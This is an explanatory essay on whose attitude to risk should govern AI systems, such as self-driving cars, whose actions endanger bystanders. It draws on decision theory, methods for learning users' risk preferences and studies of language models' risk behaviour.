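# Whose risk tolerance should govern AI actions that endanger bystanders

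## What risk tolerance means when someone else bears the risk

Risk tolerance usually means the amount of risk that a person or an organisation will accept in pursuit of a goal. An investor who can live with large losses has a high tolerance, and an adviser who manages the investor's money can adopt it because any losses fall on the person who accepted the risk. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make choices of this kind for people when they drive cars, trade in financial markets and act through their users' accounts. Many of these choices also endanger people who neither chose to use the system nor agreed to the danger, which raises the question of whose risk tolerance should govern what the system may do. Decision theory, ethics and law all bear on the answer. The answer also depends on what "risk tolerance" means, because people use the term for at least three different things.

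### A car behind a cyclist

A self-driving car carrying a passenger who is late comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow stretch of road. Passing now would save 40 seconds but create a 2 in a million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist. Waiting for the road to widen would avoid that risk. If, for illustration, the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour and a serious injury costs $1.5 million, the 40 seconds are worth $0.22 and the expected harm (the cost of the injury multiplied by its probability) is $3.

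The passenger is the user, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. The cyclist is a bystander, someone the AI's action puts at risk who neither uses the AI nor agreed to the risk. The car's designer is the company that decides how its software behaves, and the regulator is the public body that decides which such cars may use the road. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whom a machine like this stands in for. A low-level proxy stands in for the individual user it replaces, here the passenger, who would otherwise be driving. A high-level proxy stands in for those who set the behaviour of many machines, such as designers and regulators, so neither kind stands in for the cyclist.

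The usual definitions of risk tolerance suit the investor. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an organisation's or AI actor's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The same text notes that the people harmed are not always direct users, and that the risk left after precautions can fall on them. But its definition does not fit cases where someone else bears the risk. The passenger in the example bears none of it. The passenger may be ready to let the cyclist bear it, but that is a different trait.

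### Attitude, weight and limit

Decision theorists mostly use "risk tolerance" to mean *risk attitude*, which is how much weight someone gives to the worse possible outcomes of a choice, once the probabilities and values of the outcomes are fixed. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate it with two diners, Nate and Kate. Each can go to a mediocre restaurant that will certainly seat them or a fashionable one that takes no reservations, where both put their chance of a table at about half. Both value dinner at the fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at the mediocre one. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate goes to the mediocre one. They agree about every value and probability, so their choices differ because they treat risk differently.

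Caution can have another source, though. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. The first drinker's preference comes from how their body handles coffee. It is an example of what economists call diminishing marginal utility, where each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Only the second drinker shows what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion.

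*Weight on others* is how much a harm to someone else counts in a decision, compared with the same harm to oneself. It doesn't apply to Nate and Kate, because only their own dinners are at stake. It matters a great deal in the car, where the passenger gains the 40 seconds but only the cyclist is injured.

Engineers and regulators often use "risk tolerance" to mean a *risk limit*, a level of risk above which no benefit justifies an action, or above which the action is acceptable only where nothing safer is available. Suppose a regulator set the limit at a 1 in a million chance of serious injury per manoeuvre. The car could then not pass the cyclist, whether the passenger was late for a film or for surgery. NIST sets no such number for AI, but it says development and deployment should stop where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels". A limit used alone can also be too lenient.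 If passing carried a risk of 0.5 in a million, it would fall within the regulator's limit, but the expected harm to the cyclist, $0.75, would still be more than three times what the passenger gained.

### Why a passenger who passes need not be risk tolerant

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximise expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

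EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the values (utilities) of the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Someone who follows this rule is risk neutral, which means they consider only the average of the outcomes, not the spread. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between them, though few people would be.

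The discussion so far assumes that utility measures how much outcomes are worth to the chooser. Thoma calls this the substantive reading and finds it widespread among moral philosophers and AI designers. Many economists instead treat utility as a summary of a person's choices, so the utility numbers can reflect the person's caution about risk as well as how much they value the outcomes. We use the substantive reading here because it separates the value of outcomes from attitudes to risk, and we measure value in dollars.

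Set the value of waiting at zero. For a chooser who counts the cyclist's injury in full, passing scores

EU(pass) = 0.22 − (0.000002 × 1,500,000) = 0.22 − 3 = −2.78

A risk-neutral chooser who counts the possible harm to the cyclist in full will wait, because waiting has a much higher expected value. This choice requires no special caution.

Let w be the weight a passenger gives to others, with w = 1 for someone who counts the cyclist's injury like their own and w = 0 for someone who ignores it. Passing scores 0.22 − 3w, which is positive when w is below about 0.074. So a passenger who wants the car to pass may be risk neutral and simply count the cyclist at less than a thirteenth of themselves. A passenger could also want to pass for more innocent reasons, either because their time is worth more than $270 an hour or because they believe the true risk is below about 0.15 in a million. It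 would be wrong to describe any of these passengers as "risk tolerant".

We can distinguish tolerance for risk from lack of concern for the cyclist by imagining the passenger on the bicycle. If the passenger would not accept the same chance of injury to themselves to save 40 seconds, then they were willing to pass because they gave little weight to the cyclist's safety. Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that nobody should fit a self-driving system to the preferences of a driver who goes 30 miles an hour over the limit and cuts across lanes, because they consider that driver's attitude to risk unreasonable. That driver is also in danger, so the behaviour is some evidence of their attitude to risk. A passenger's willingness to pass a cyclist closely is much poorer evidence, because the car protects the passenger from nearly all the risk.

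### Adding a risk attitude to the sum

What changes if the chooser is not risk neutral? The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, holds that a person facing a gamble has to settle how good each outcome is, how likely it is, and also how far to trade value in the worse scenarios against value in the better ones. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r for this last matter. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Then

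REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The formula starts with u₁, the utility of the worst outcome, which counts in full because the chooser is certain to do at least that well. Each later term adds the improvement from one outcome to the next better one. Expected utility would multiply that improvement by the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome, whereas Buchak multiplies it by r of that probability. The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(q) = q, the rule is the same as expected utility.

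Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. Its expected utility is 50. A chooser with the risk function r(q) = q² gives the half chance of gaining 300 over the worst case a weight of only a quarter. The bet's value is then −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the chooser refuses it. With the risk-inclined function r(q) = √q, the same bet has a value of about 112.

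Both functions belong to the family r(q) = q^k, where k above 1 means risk averse and k below 1 means risk inclined. For the car, write p for the probability of injury and H for its cost. Passing has two possible outcomes, an injury worth 0.22 − H and a clear pass worth 0.22, so

REU(pass) = (0.22 − H) + (1 − p)^k × H = 0.22 − H × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

When p is tiny, (1 − p)^k is almost exactly 1 − kp. The expression in square brackets is then kp, and

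REU(pass) ≈ 0.22 − k × pH = 0.22 − 3k

For a small chance of harm, k multiplies the expected harm. A chooser with k = 2 counts the $3 as $6, while one with k = ½ counts it as $1.50 and still waits. If the cyclist's harm counts in full, only a chooser with k below about 0.074 would favour passing, and someone with so low a k would value a 1 per cent chance of a prize at about 71 per cent of the prize. Such people must be rare. In lottery experiments by Holt and Laury (2002), which Clatterbuck and colleagues summarise, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk averse and only 6 to 15 per cent were inclined towards risk.

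When we include the weight on others (w) again, the score for passing is roughly 0.22 − 3wk, where k is how much the passenger's risk attitude multiplies bad outcomes. The score depends on w and k only through their product. A passenger who counts the cyclist at half (w = ½) and doubles bad outcomes (k = 2) therefore makes the same choice as an impartial, risk-neutral one (w = k = 1), and nobody could tell the two apart by watching which cars pass. This is one reason why it is hard to infer people's attitudes from their behaviour.

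The choice of k does matter in closer cases. Suppose the road stays narrow for so long that waiting would delay the car by 13.5 minutes, worth $4.50. Counting the cyclist in full, a risk-neutral chooser passes, since $4.50 is more than $3, while a chooser with k = 2 waits, since $4.50 is less than $6. Whenever the delay is worth between $3 and $6, the car's behaviour depends on whose risk attitude it uses.

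For other shapes of r, the multiplier on a small expected harm is the slope of r at q = 1, where success is nearly certain. Two people can treat coin flips identically and still differ over the cyclist, because choices about coin flips depend only on the middle of the curve. Some people, as Clatterbuck and colleagues note, disregard very improbable outcomes altogether. Someone who treats a chance of 2 in a million as zero sees a gain of $0.22 with no risk and passes the cyclist, however much the cyclist matters to them and however cautious they are about larger chances.

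### Is risk aversion rational?

AI designers usually set k without discussing it. Thoma observes that the standard approach is to specify an objective and then program or train the machine to maximise its expected value, which amounts to k = 1. Recent language models have also moved towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a coin-flip worth ten tokens on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched between the two at ten sure tokens, the risk-neutral point, whether the tokens went to itself, to a person or to another AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and would accept as few as about 9.1 sure tokens when choosing for itself and about 8.0 when choosing for a human.

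These results are only indirectly relevant to the cyclist. All the gambles had even odds, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The tokens also went to the party the model was choosing for, so the test measures the model's attitude to risk, not how much weight it gives to other people's interests. In a separate test with dollar payoffs, even GPT-5.6 became more cautious as the stakes rose.

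Whether a risk-neutral machine is defective depends on whether people can rationally be anything other than risk-neutral. The classic test is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. The choices can be described with a lottery of 100 tickets, one of which wins at random.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
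| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer D to C, but no set of utilities allows both. For an expected-utility maximiser, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and preferring D to C means the reverse. The table shows why. A differs from B on the first eleven tickets just as C differs from D, and the other 89 tickets pay the same within each pair. Defenders of expected utility hold that those 89 tickets should therefore make no difference to the choice, a condition known as the sure-thing principle.

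Risk-weighted expected utility can accommodate the common pattern. If k = 2 and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, then option A scores higher than B (1 to 0.9901) and D scores higher than C (0.02 to 0.0121).

Philosophers can respond in three ways, according to a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They can give up expected utility, call the common preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes until the conflict disappears. Redescription usually appeals to regret. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing and knows they threw away a million. This is somewhat plausible psychologically, but if theorists can redescribe outcomes at will, they can make almost any choice look consistent, and the theory then rules out very little.

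The case for calling the preferences irrational rests partly on the appeal of the sure-thing principle and partly on what happens to people who violate it. Before the draw, the chooser with k = 2 prefers A to B. If they then learn that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, B becomes a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which scores about 1.65 against A's 1, and they want to switch. If they learn instead that the ticket is among the other 89, they are indifferent. So they plan on A while knowing that they would no longer prefer it once they learned which group holds the winning ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories of this family. Another worry is that people who follow these theories will sometimes turn down free information.

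Buchak takes the first option and gives up expected utility. Weighting each outcome by its probability is one way to combine the values of outcomes into a value for the gamble, and she sees no special reason to prefer it to the others. She thinks people may reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk, but only within limits. Someone who never drives for fear of an accident may be perfectly coherent and still unreasonable, because they give the worst case too much importance. An example in Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) shows why differences within those limits can be reasonable. A patient who values every remaining year of life equally must choose between a treatment certain to shorten their life by two years and one with a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by eighteen. The second has the lower expected loss, 1.8 years, yet it would be odd to call the patient irrational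 for choosing the first. Under the rule above, any k greater than about 1.12 favours the first treatment.

The argument from changing plans is a serious one, but some philosophers still hold permissive views. Thoma also argues that those who control whole fleets of machines have reason to be risk neutral because they make many repeated choices, even if an individual driver may be cautious. But if more than one attitude to risk is rational, values and probabilities alone do not determine what the car should do, and someone has to choose which attitude it uses. For choices on behalf of another person, Thoma distinguishes three possible answers: use any rational attitude, use the one attitude that morality requires, or defer to the attitude of the person concerned. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) closely linked the problem to that of distributing benefits and burdens across people. Deference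 is the simplest answer when one patient both gains and loses by the choice. It is ambiguous for the car, because the passenger and the cyclist may have different attitudes, and deferring to one may override the other.

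## How a machine learns its user's risk preferences

A car that deferred to its passenger's attitude to risk would need to find out what that attitude is. Passengers cannot state a value of k, since hardly anyone knows their own. In the last of the three papers in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck and colleagues split the task into three steps: collect the user's behaviour or judgements, fit a model of the attitude behind them, and use the model to choose actions the user would approve of. They attribute most of the difficulty to people's inconsistent choices under risk. Better learning algorithms may therefore not remove it.

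### Copying, instructing and asking

The most direct method is imitation. A system trained on records of someone's driving can learn to do what that driver did in similar traffic, which engineers call behavioural cloning. This requires no account of why the driver acted, but without one the system has little guidance on roads unlike those in the records. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a way of scoring outcomes, called a reward function, under which the recorded behaviour would be the best available. The system can then use the same function to work out what to do in other situations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. This improved the quality of recommended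 routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

A machine that learns by imitation needs good records of its user's choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues want these records to include the options the user turned down, and failures as well as successes. For example, a log that recorded every time a driver passed a cyclist, but none of the times the driver stayed behind, would make almost any driver look reckless.

Users can also tell the system how much risk to take, through a setting or a written instruction. A language model might also infer this from hints, such as repeated questions about worst cases. But an instruction helps only if users know their own attitude to risk and can put it into words. Language models also tend to overgeneralise from instructions, so a request for caution about restaurant bookings might affect how an assistant handles savings.

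A third method, preference modelling, offers the user pairs of options, asks which is better and fits a reward function that predicts the answers. For risk, the options are usually lotteries. In a list of ten choices that Holt and Laury used in 2002, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both, and rises from 1 in 10 on the first line to certainty on the last. A risk-neutral person picks A on the first four lines and B after that. Under the risk-weighted rule, with dollars as the measure of value and q as the chance of the higher prize, B is better when

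0.10 + 3.75q^k > 1.60 + 0.40q^k, that is, when q^k > 0.448

Someone who first switches to B on the seventh line must therefore have a k between about 1.6 and 2.3.

People's answers about hypothetical lotteries predict their real choices poorly. When Holt and Laury paid out the winnings, people were more cautious than they had been in imagined choices. They also became more cautious as the real stakes rose, while higher imagined stakes made little difference. An assistant calibrated on imagined lotteries would therefore tend to take more risk with its user's money than the user would.

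A constant error of this kind would be easy to correct. It is harder to correct for methods that rank people differently. The more cautious of two people on one test may be the less cautious on another. Holt and Laury called this inconsistency troubling in a later review of such experiments. No single value of k explains why many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

Asking people to rate their own willingness to take risks is much cruder but works better. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that these ratings predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. Ratings for separate areas, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5 with one another, and a single underlying trait accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into broad classes by a rating from 0 to 10.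 In their illustration, an assistant gets someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant can then adjust to the user's behaviour in each area separately, without applying what it learns about flights to investments.

The proposal is sensible for a trip to the airport, where the user bears the loss if they miss the flight. It is less useful when the user's car is behind a cyclist, because the ratings and lotteries don't measure how much weight the user gives to other people. The lotteries also involve large probabilities, so they can't be used to identify users who disregard very small ones.

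### Inferring caution from driving

Most inverse reinforcement learning fixes k at 1, which assumes that people maximise expected reward, so it can explain a driver's caution only as a strong dislike of crashes. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) also fitted the attitude to risk, extending earlier work by Anirudha Majumdar, Marco Pavone and others. They assume that a driver judges each action by a risk measure, a rule that turns a range of possible costs into a single number. Their leading example is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost in the worst cases. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets what share of cases counts as the worst.

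Suppose that following another car closely has 100 equally likely outcomes. In 90 of them it costs nothing, in eight the driver brakes hard at a cost of $10, and in two the cars touch at a cost of $100. Then

expected cost = (8 × 10 + 2 × 100) / 100 = $2.80

CVaR at α = 0.1 = (8 × 10 + 2 × 100) / 10 = $28

With α = 1, CVaR counts every case and so equals the expected cost. If hanging back always costs $5 in lost time, a driver with α = 1 follows closely and one with α = 0.1 hangs back. The choice switches at α = 0.56, where the CVaR of following closely is also $5.

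If α is larger than the cyclist's chance of injury, the worst cases include every injury, and the expected harm of $3 counts as $3/α. So 1/α has the same effect as k, and setting α to ½ doubles the weight on the harm, as k = 2 does. Because α cannot exceed 1, CVaR can describe neutral and cautious users but not risk-inclined ones.

Singh and colleagues assume only that drivers use a risk measure from the broad "coherent" family, which includes CVaR. They rely on a theorem that every such measure equals the highest expected cost across some set of probability distributions. In the example, CVaR with α = 0.1 allows each outcome up to ten times its true probability. The expected cost is highest when the 2 per cent chance of contact becomes 20 per cent and hard braking gets the other 80 per cent, which again gives $28.

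The algorithm fits this set of distributions to the situation at each moment (the cars' positions and speeds) and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. The simplest version starts with every possible distribution, assumes that each observed action was the driver's best, and discards the distributions that conflict with that assumption. The version for continuous driving allows for mistakes by assuming only that the driver is more likely to choose better actions. It also estimates how much the driver wants to avoid each kind of bad outcome, such as falling behind or leaving the road.

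Ten people in a driving simulator had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the simulator picked the leading car's next move: carry on, accelerate or brake, each with a probability of 30 per cent, or change lanes, at 10 per cent. The researchers told participants the possible moves but not their probabilities. They fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another. Its errors in predicting the distance between the cars were 2.6 to 22 per cent smaller than those of a risk-neutral model. The improvement was largest for a driver who kept about six car lengths back and smallest for one who kept about three back and seemed risk neutral.

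This experiment is small, but it suggests that a minute of driving contains usable information about caution. It is less clear whether that information reflects the driver's beliefs or their attitude to risk. For the most cautious driver, the fitted probability that the leading car would brake ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. The driver may have expected braking more than half the time, or may have judged the chance correctly and given the bad case extra weight. Either would produce the same driving, and the fitted set combines the two.

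*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) describes a more recent method, which asks the user questions instead of observing them. The program starts with a short list of candidate risk functions, which are closely related to Buchak's r. It usually takes the two most probable candidates and asks the user to choose between two portfolios that those candidates rank differently. Each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the candidate it supports by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2.72, a candidate supported by three more answers than the other becomes about 20 times as probable.

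The method can work even if users sometimes make mistakes. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the right candidate exponentially fast if, on every question, the user's chance of picking the option they prefer stays above some level greater than one half. The proof assumes that the right candidate is on the list. The list is short because different risk functions may rank all the available options identically, and then no choice among those options can tell them apart. Their sample portfolios give losses in steps of ten percentage points, so choices among them would reveal as little about a chance of 2 in a million as choices among Holt and Laury's lotteries.

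### Four explanations for one pass

Rawat and Rust describe an *identification problem* common to economics and machine learning: many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The cyclist example has this problem in a simple form. Let v be the value of the passenger's time in dollars an hour, and let p be the chance of injury that the passenger believes in, which may not be the true one. Forty seconds is one ninetieth of an hour, so the passenger wants to pass when

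v/90 > w × k × p × 1,500,000

For an impartial, risk-neutral passenger with accurate beliefs and time worth $20 an hour, the left side is $0.222 and the right side is $3, so the passenger waits. Changing one quantity at a time gives four other passengers who would pass.

| What differs | Condition for passing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the cyclist (w) | 3w < 0.222 | below 0.074 |
| Risk attitude (k) | 3k < 0.222 | below 0.074 |
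| Believed chance of injury (p) | 1,500,000p < 0.222 | below 0.15 in a million |
| Value of time (v) | v/90 > 3 | above $270 an hour |

A pass doesn't prove that any one of the four quantities is extreme, because moderate values can combine to produce it. For example, a risk-neutral passenger who gives harm to the cyclist half weight, believes the chance of harm is 0.5 in a million and values time at $40 an hour wants to pass, because the gain of $0.44 exceeds the weighted harm of $0.375.

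The weight on the cyclist (w) and the risk attitude (k) are especially hard to separate because, when the chance of injury is small, only their product affects the choice. This is true for every delay and every severity of injury, so recording more passes would not help. A low w and a low k lead to noticeably different choices only when injury is likely. If passing were certain to injure the cyclist, a passenger with w = 0.074 would count 7.4 per cent of the harm, while one with k = 0.074 would count all of it. Nobody can ethically collect real choices of that kind, and imagined ones are unreliable.

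Singh and colleagues' method involves a similar product. When they do not know a driver's costs, their algorithm first fits the products of probabilities and cost weights. It then separates the two using the fact that probabilities add up to one, and scales the weights so that they do too. This requires the product for every outcome. An injury to the cyclist occurs in only one outcome, so the driver's behaviour determines one of the products but not the others.

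Other kinds of data would reveal more. Toll roads can show how much a person values time without endangering anyone. Someone whose time is worth $270 an hour will pay up to $4.50 to save a minute, while someone whose time is worth $20 an hour will pay about 33 cents. The car could test for a mistaken belief by telling the passenger how often such passes injure cyclists and checking whether they still want to pass. To measure k, the system needs choices that endanger only the user, such as how fast to take a wet bend on an empty road, because w doesn't affect those choices.

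Suppose these data show a passenger who values time at $20 an hour, knows the true chance of injury and has k = 2. If this passenger still wants to pass, 6w must be less than 0.222, so w is below 0.037, or one twenty-seventh. If a risk-neutral passenger wanted to make the same pass, w would only have to be below about one thirteenth. The more careful passengers are with their own safety, the less weight they must be giving to the cyclist if they still want to pass.

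This calculation assumes that people are as cautious about risks to others as about risks to themselves, which may be false. Even self-reported attitudes to driving and to money are only moderately correlated. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious when choosing for a human than for itself, and people may also be more cautious when choosing for others.

A wrong explanation does little damage while the system only predicts whether this passenger will pass cyclists. It becomes harmful if an assistant uses the same profile for other decisions. Someone who passes because they disregard the cyclist may be very careful with their savings, but an assistant that records them as having k = 0.074 will stake those savings on very long odds. An accurate profile would avoid that mistake, though whether the assistant should use it at all when deciding how much risk to impose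 on the cyclist is a separate question.

### The attitudes language models start with

An assistant built on a language model has risk preferences before it learns anything about its user. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 models and found that they were stable within each model but varied between models. Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk averse, and a 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

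The most direct evidence is an experiment in Ouyang, Yun and Zheng's *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), an earlier version of the work that covered 30 models. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, for each of the three qualities and one copy for all three together. Asked about its attitude to risk, the copy trained for all three gave risk-averse answers 98 per cent of the time. It also invested the least in a bet with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. The bet is a rough measure of caution. Its expected gain is zero, so under the risk-weighted rule anyone with k above 1 should stake nothing, and the amount invested cannot distinguish slight caution from extreme caution.

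Explicit instructions to love risk did not easily reverse the change, so in any system that relies on instruction, a user who asks for boldness may get only part of it. Training for all three qualities also lowered the model's forecasts of companies' investment, from an average score of 0.124 to 0.001. Forecasts reflect beliefs about what will happen, so the training may have altered the model's beliefs as well as its attitude to risk. If it did, a cautious choice by such a model is as hard to interpret as the passenger's.

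Newer models trained to reason step by step are closer to risk-neutral. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral agent, which always maximises expected payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

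Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference. That fits the near-neutral choices of GPT-5.6 described earlier. It also makes Mistral 7B, which had no such training, a weak guide to current assistants. Safety training may still make assistants more cautious while mathematical training moves them closer to neutral, and the balance could differ between models.

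Some models may have no single attitude to risk. The conversational models in the experiment often changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or described gains as losses, so a value of k fitted to those answers partly reflects how the questions were asked. To address this, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's portfolio choices are consistent, as well as estimating its risk preference. For instance, it tests whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

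All these experiments used money or similar payoffs, and none put a bystander at risk. Training for harmlessness is meant to stop a model from hurting people, so it could plausibly make the model more cautious and also increase the weight it gives to other people. Bets that affect only the model or its user can measure only the caution. If an assistant trained this way kept the car behind the cyclist, its choices between lotteries would not show whether it was avoiding risk in general or protecting the cyclist.

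## The user's risk tolerance as the standard

An AI that has accurately learned its user's attitude to risk may still be wrong to act on it when someone else could get hurt. The case for acting on the user's attitude rests on four premises.

1. The AI stands in for its user, so it should choose as the user would choose on reflection.
2. People already decide how cautious to be, within the law, and they should not lose that freedom by handing a task to a machine.
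3. Users will have to answer for what the AI does, and it is unfair to make people answer for choices they had no say in.
4. Reasonable people differ about risk, so companies and governments should not impose one attitude on everyone.

All four are plausible for an investor whose own savings are at stake. They are less secure for the passenger behind the cyclist.

### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of thinking about an AI that acts for someone. A *proxy agent* represents its user, as an estate executor or a personal assistant does, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. An *off-the-shelf tool* is only a means to a good result. Its developers set its attitude to risk, or offer a few versions with known track records, and the user picks one. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to the menu of portfolios that a broker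 offers to ordinary investors. In one such menu, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent along the way, and to $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent. Investors can choose between the portfolios on the menu, but none is made up entirely of stocks.

Which model fits depends partly on whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with the client's retirement savings, and wins. If the client values caution only as a way of getting money, they have lost nothing. If they also care about not having their savings gambled, they have lost something despite being richer. Many people would feel this way, which is a good reason for an assistant to defer to its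 user about the user's own savings. But the same reasoning favours the cyclist on the road, who may equally object to someone gambling with their safety.

A representative also can't acquire permissions that the person they represent never had. Someone with power of attorney can sell that person's house but not the neighbour's. If it would be wrong for the passenger to pass the cyclist when driving, it is also wrong for the car to do so on the passenger's behalf, however faithfully it copies them. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that human representatives' duties depend partly on how their work affects people outside the relationship. Lawyers, for instance, have to follow professional standards as well as their clients' wishes. So the proxy model can guide how the car uses the passenger's permissions, but not establish what they are.

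### The freedom drivers already have

A defender of the user's risk tolerance as the standard can reply that drivers have some permission to endanger others. One driver keeps six car lengths back and another keeps three, and nobody asks the people around them which they would prefer. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that drivers may differ in caution within limits. If a person may drive fairly boldly, it seems arbitrary to forbid their self-driving car from doing the same.

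The strength of this reply depends on why drivers have the freedom. Some of the reasons are practical. Thoma points out that drivers in danger have little time to reflect, so we often excuse them for not following guidelines, and that they would accept only so much micromanagement by the state. Neither reason applies as strongly to software. Its designers have months to decide how it should behave, and a regulator can change that behaviour without supervising anyone's driving.

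The law may also treat a choice made in advance differently from one made at the wheel. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider a driver whose car will kill several pedestrians unless it swerves and kills one passer-by instead. They think the law could excuse a driver who stayed on course, because it condemns deliberately causing a death more than failing to prevent one. It would not excuse someone who programmed a car to do the same, because that person would have chosen the larger number of deaths beforehand.

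Drivers' freedom may still matter, and Thoma counts it as a real loss when companies or governments take over decisions that individuals used to make. But the reply shows only that users may choose among the options the law allows, not that the law must allow a machine the same options as a human driver.

### Answering for the machine

Thoma offers two arguments for treating an AI as a low-level proxy, a stand-in for its individual user. One starts from the worry that nobody will be responsible when a machine causes harm. If the only way to avoid this is to hold users responsible, they would answer for choices they did not design, and that may make sense only to someone who controls many machines at once. To be fair to users, the machine should make choices justifiable from the user's own point of view.

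The argument assumes that only users can plausibly bear the responsibility, an assumption Thoma notes is contested. Who is held responsible varies in practice. German law makes individual users liable for damage caused by parking-distance systems. Clatterbuck and colleagues, following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, contrast two crashes in 2016. When a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck, it could make sense to hold the driver accountable, assuming the driver had been told to supervise the car. When a Google self-driving car hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility, and Clatterbuck and colleagues assume that the person inside was neither asked nor able to supervise the car. If responsibility can move to the company, fairness to users does not require the car to act according to their attitude to risk.

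Even where users do remain responsible, fairness generally gives them a good claim to make the car more careful than its default, but a much weaker claim to make it less careful. Suppose the passenger would have waited behind the cyclist, but the car passes because its designer preferred a bolder style, and the cyclist is hurt. The passenger has a strong complaint about having to answer for that injury. Now suppose the passenger would have passed, but the car waits. The passenger has lost 40 seconds and has no injury to answer for. Extra caution can sometimes cause harm too, since a car that brakes too readily may cause a collision behind it.

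Thoma also considers the feelings of users, who decide to use the machine, may see an accident happen, and have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a choice they had no influence over is a considerable burden. This is a further reason to let cautious passengers ask for more caution, but hardly one to let bold passengers ask for less.

### Neutrality between whom?

Thoma's other argument appeals to liberal neutrality, the principle that those in power should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. One way to respect it is to let individuals make some moral decisions for themselves. If more than one attitude to risk is reasonable, as many philosophers believe, a car could let its user choose a risk setting.

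Avoiding the longer delay behind the cyclist is worth $4.50 to the passenger. At that value, a risk-neutral passenger wants to pass and one with k = 2 wants to wait. Personal settings give both passengers what they want, so the manufacturer does not take sides between them. But a cyclist with k = 2 would want both cars to wait, and the settings give that cyclist no influence. They therefore favour the passenger over the cyclist, whose attitude to risk is just as reasonable.

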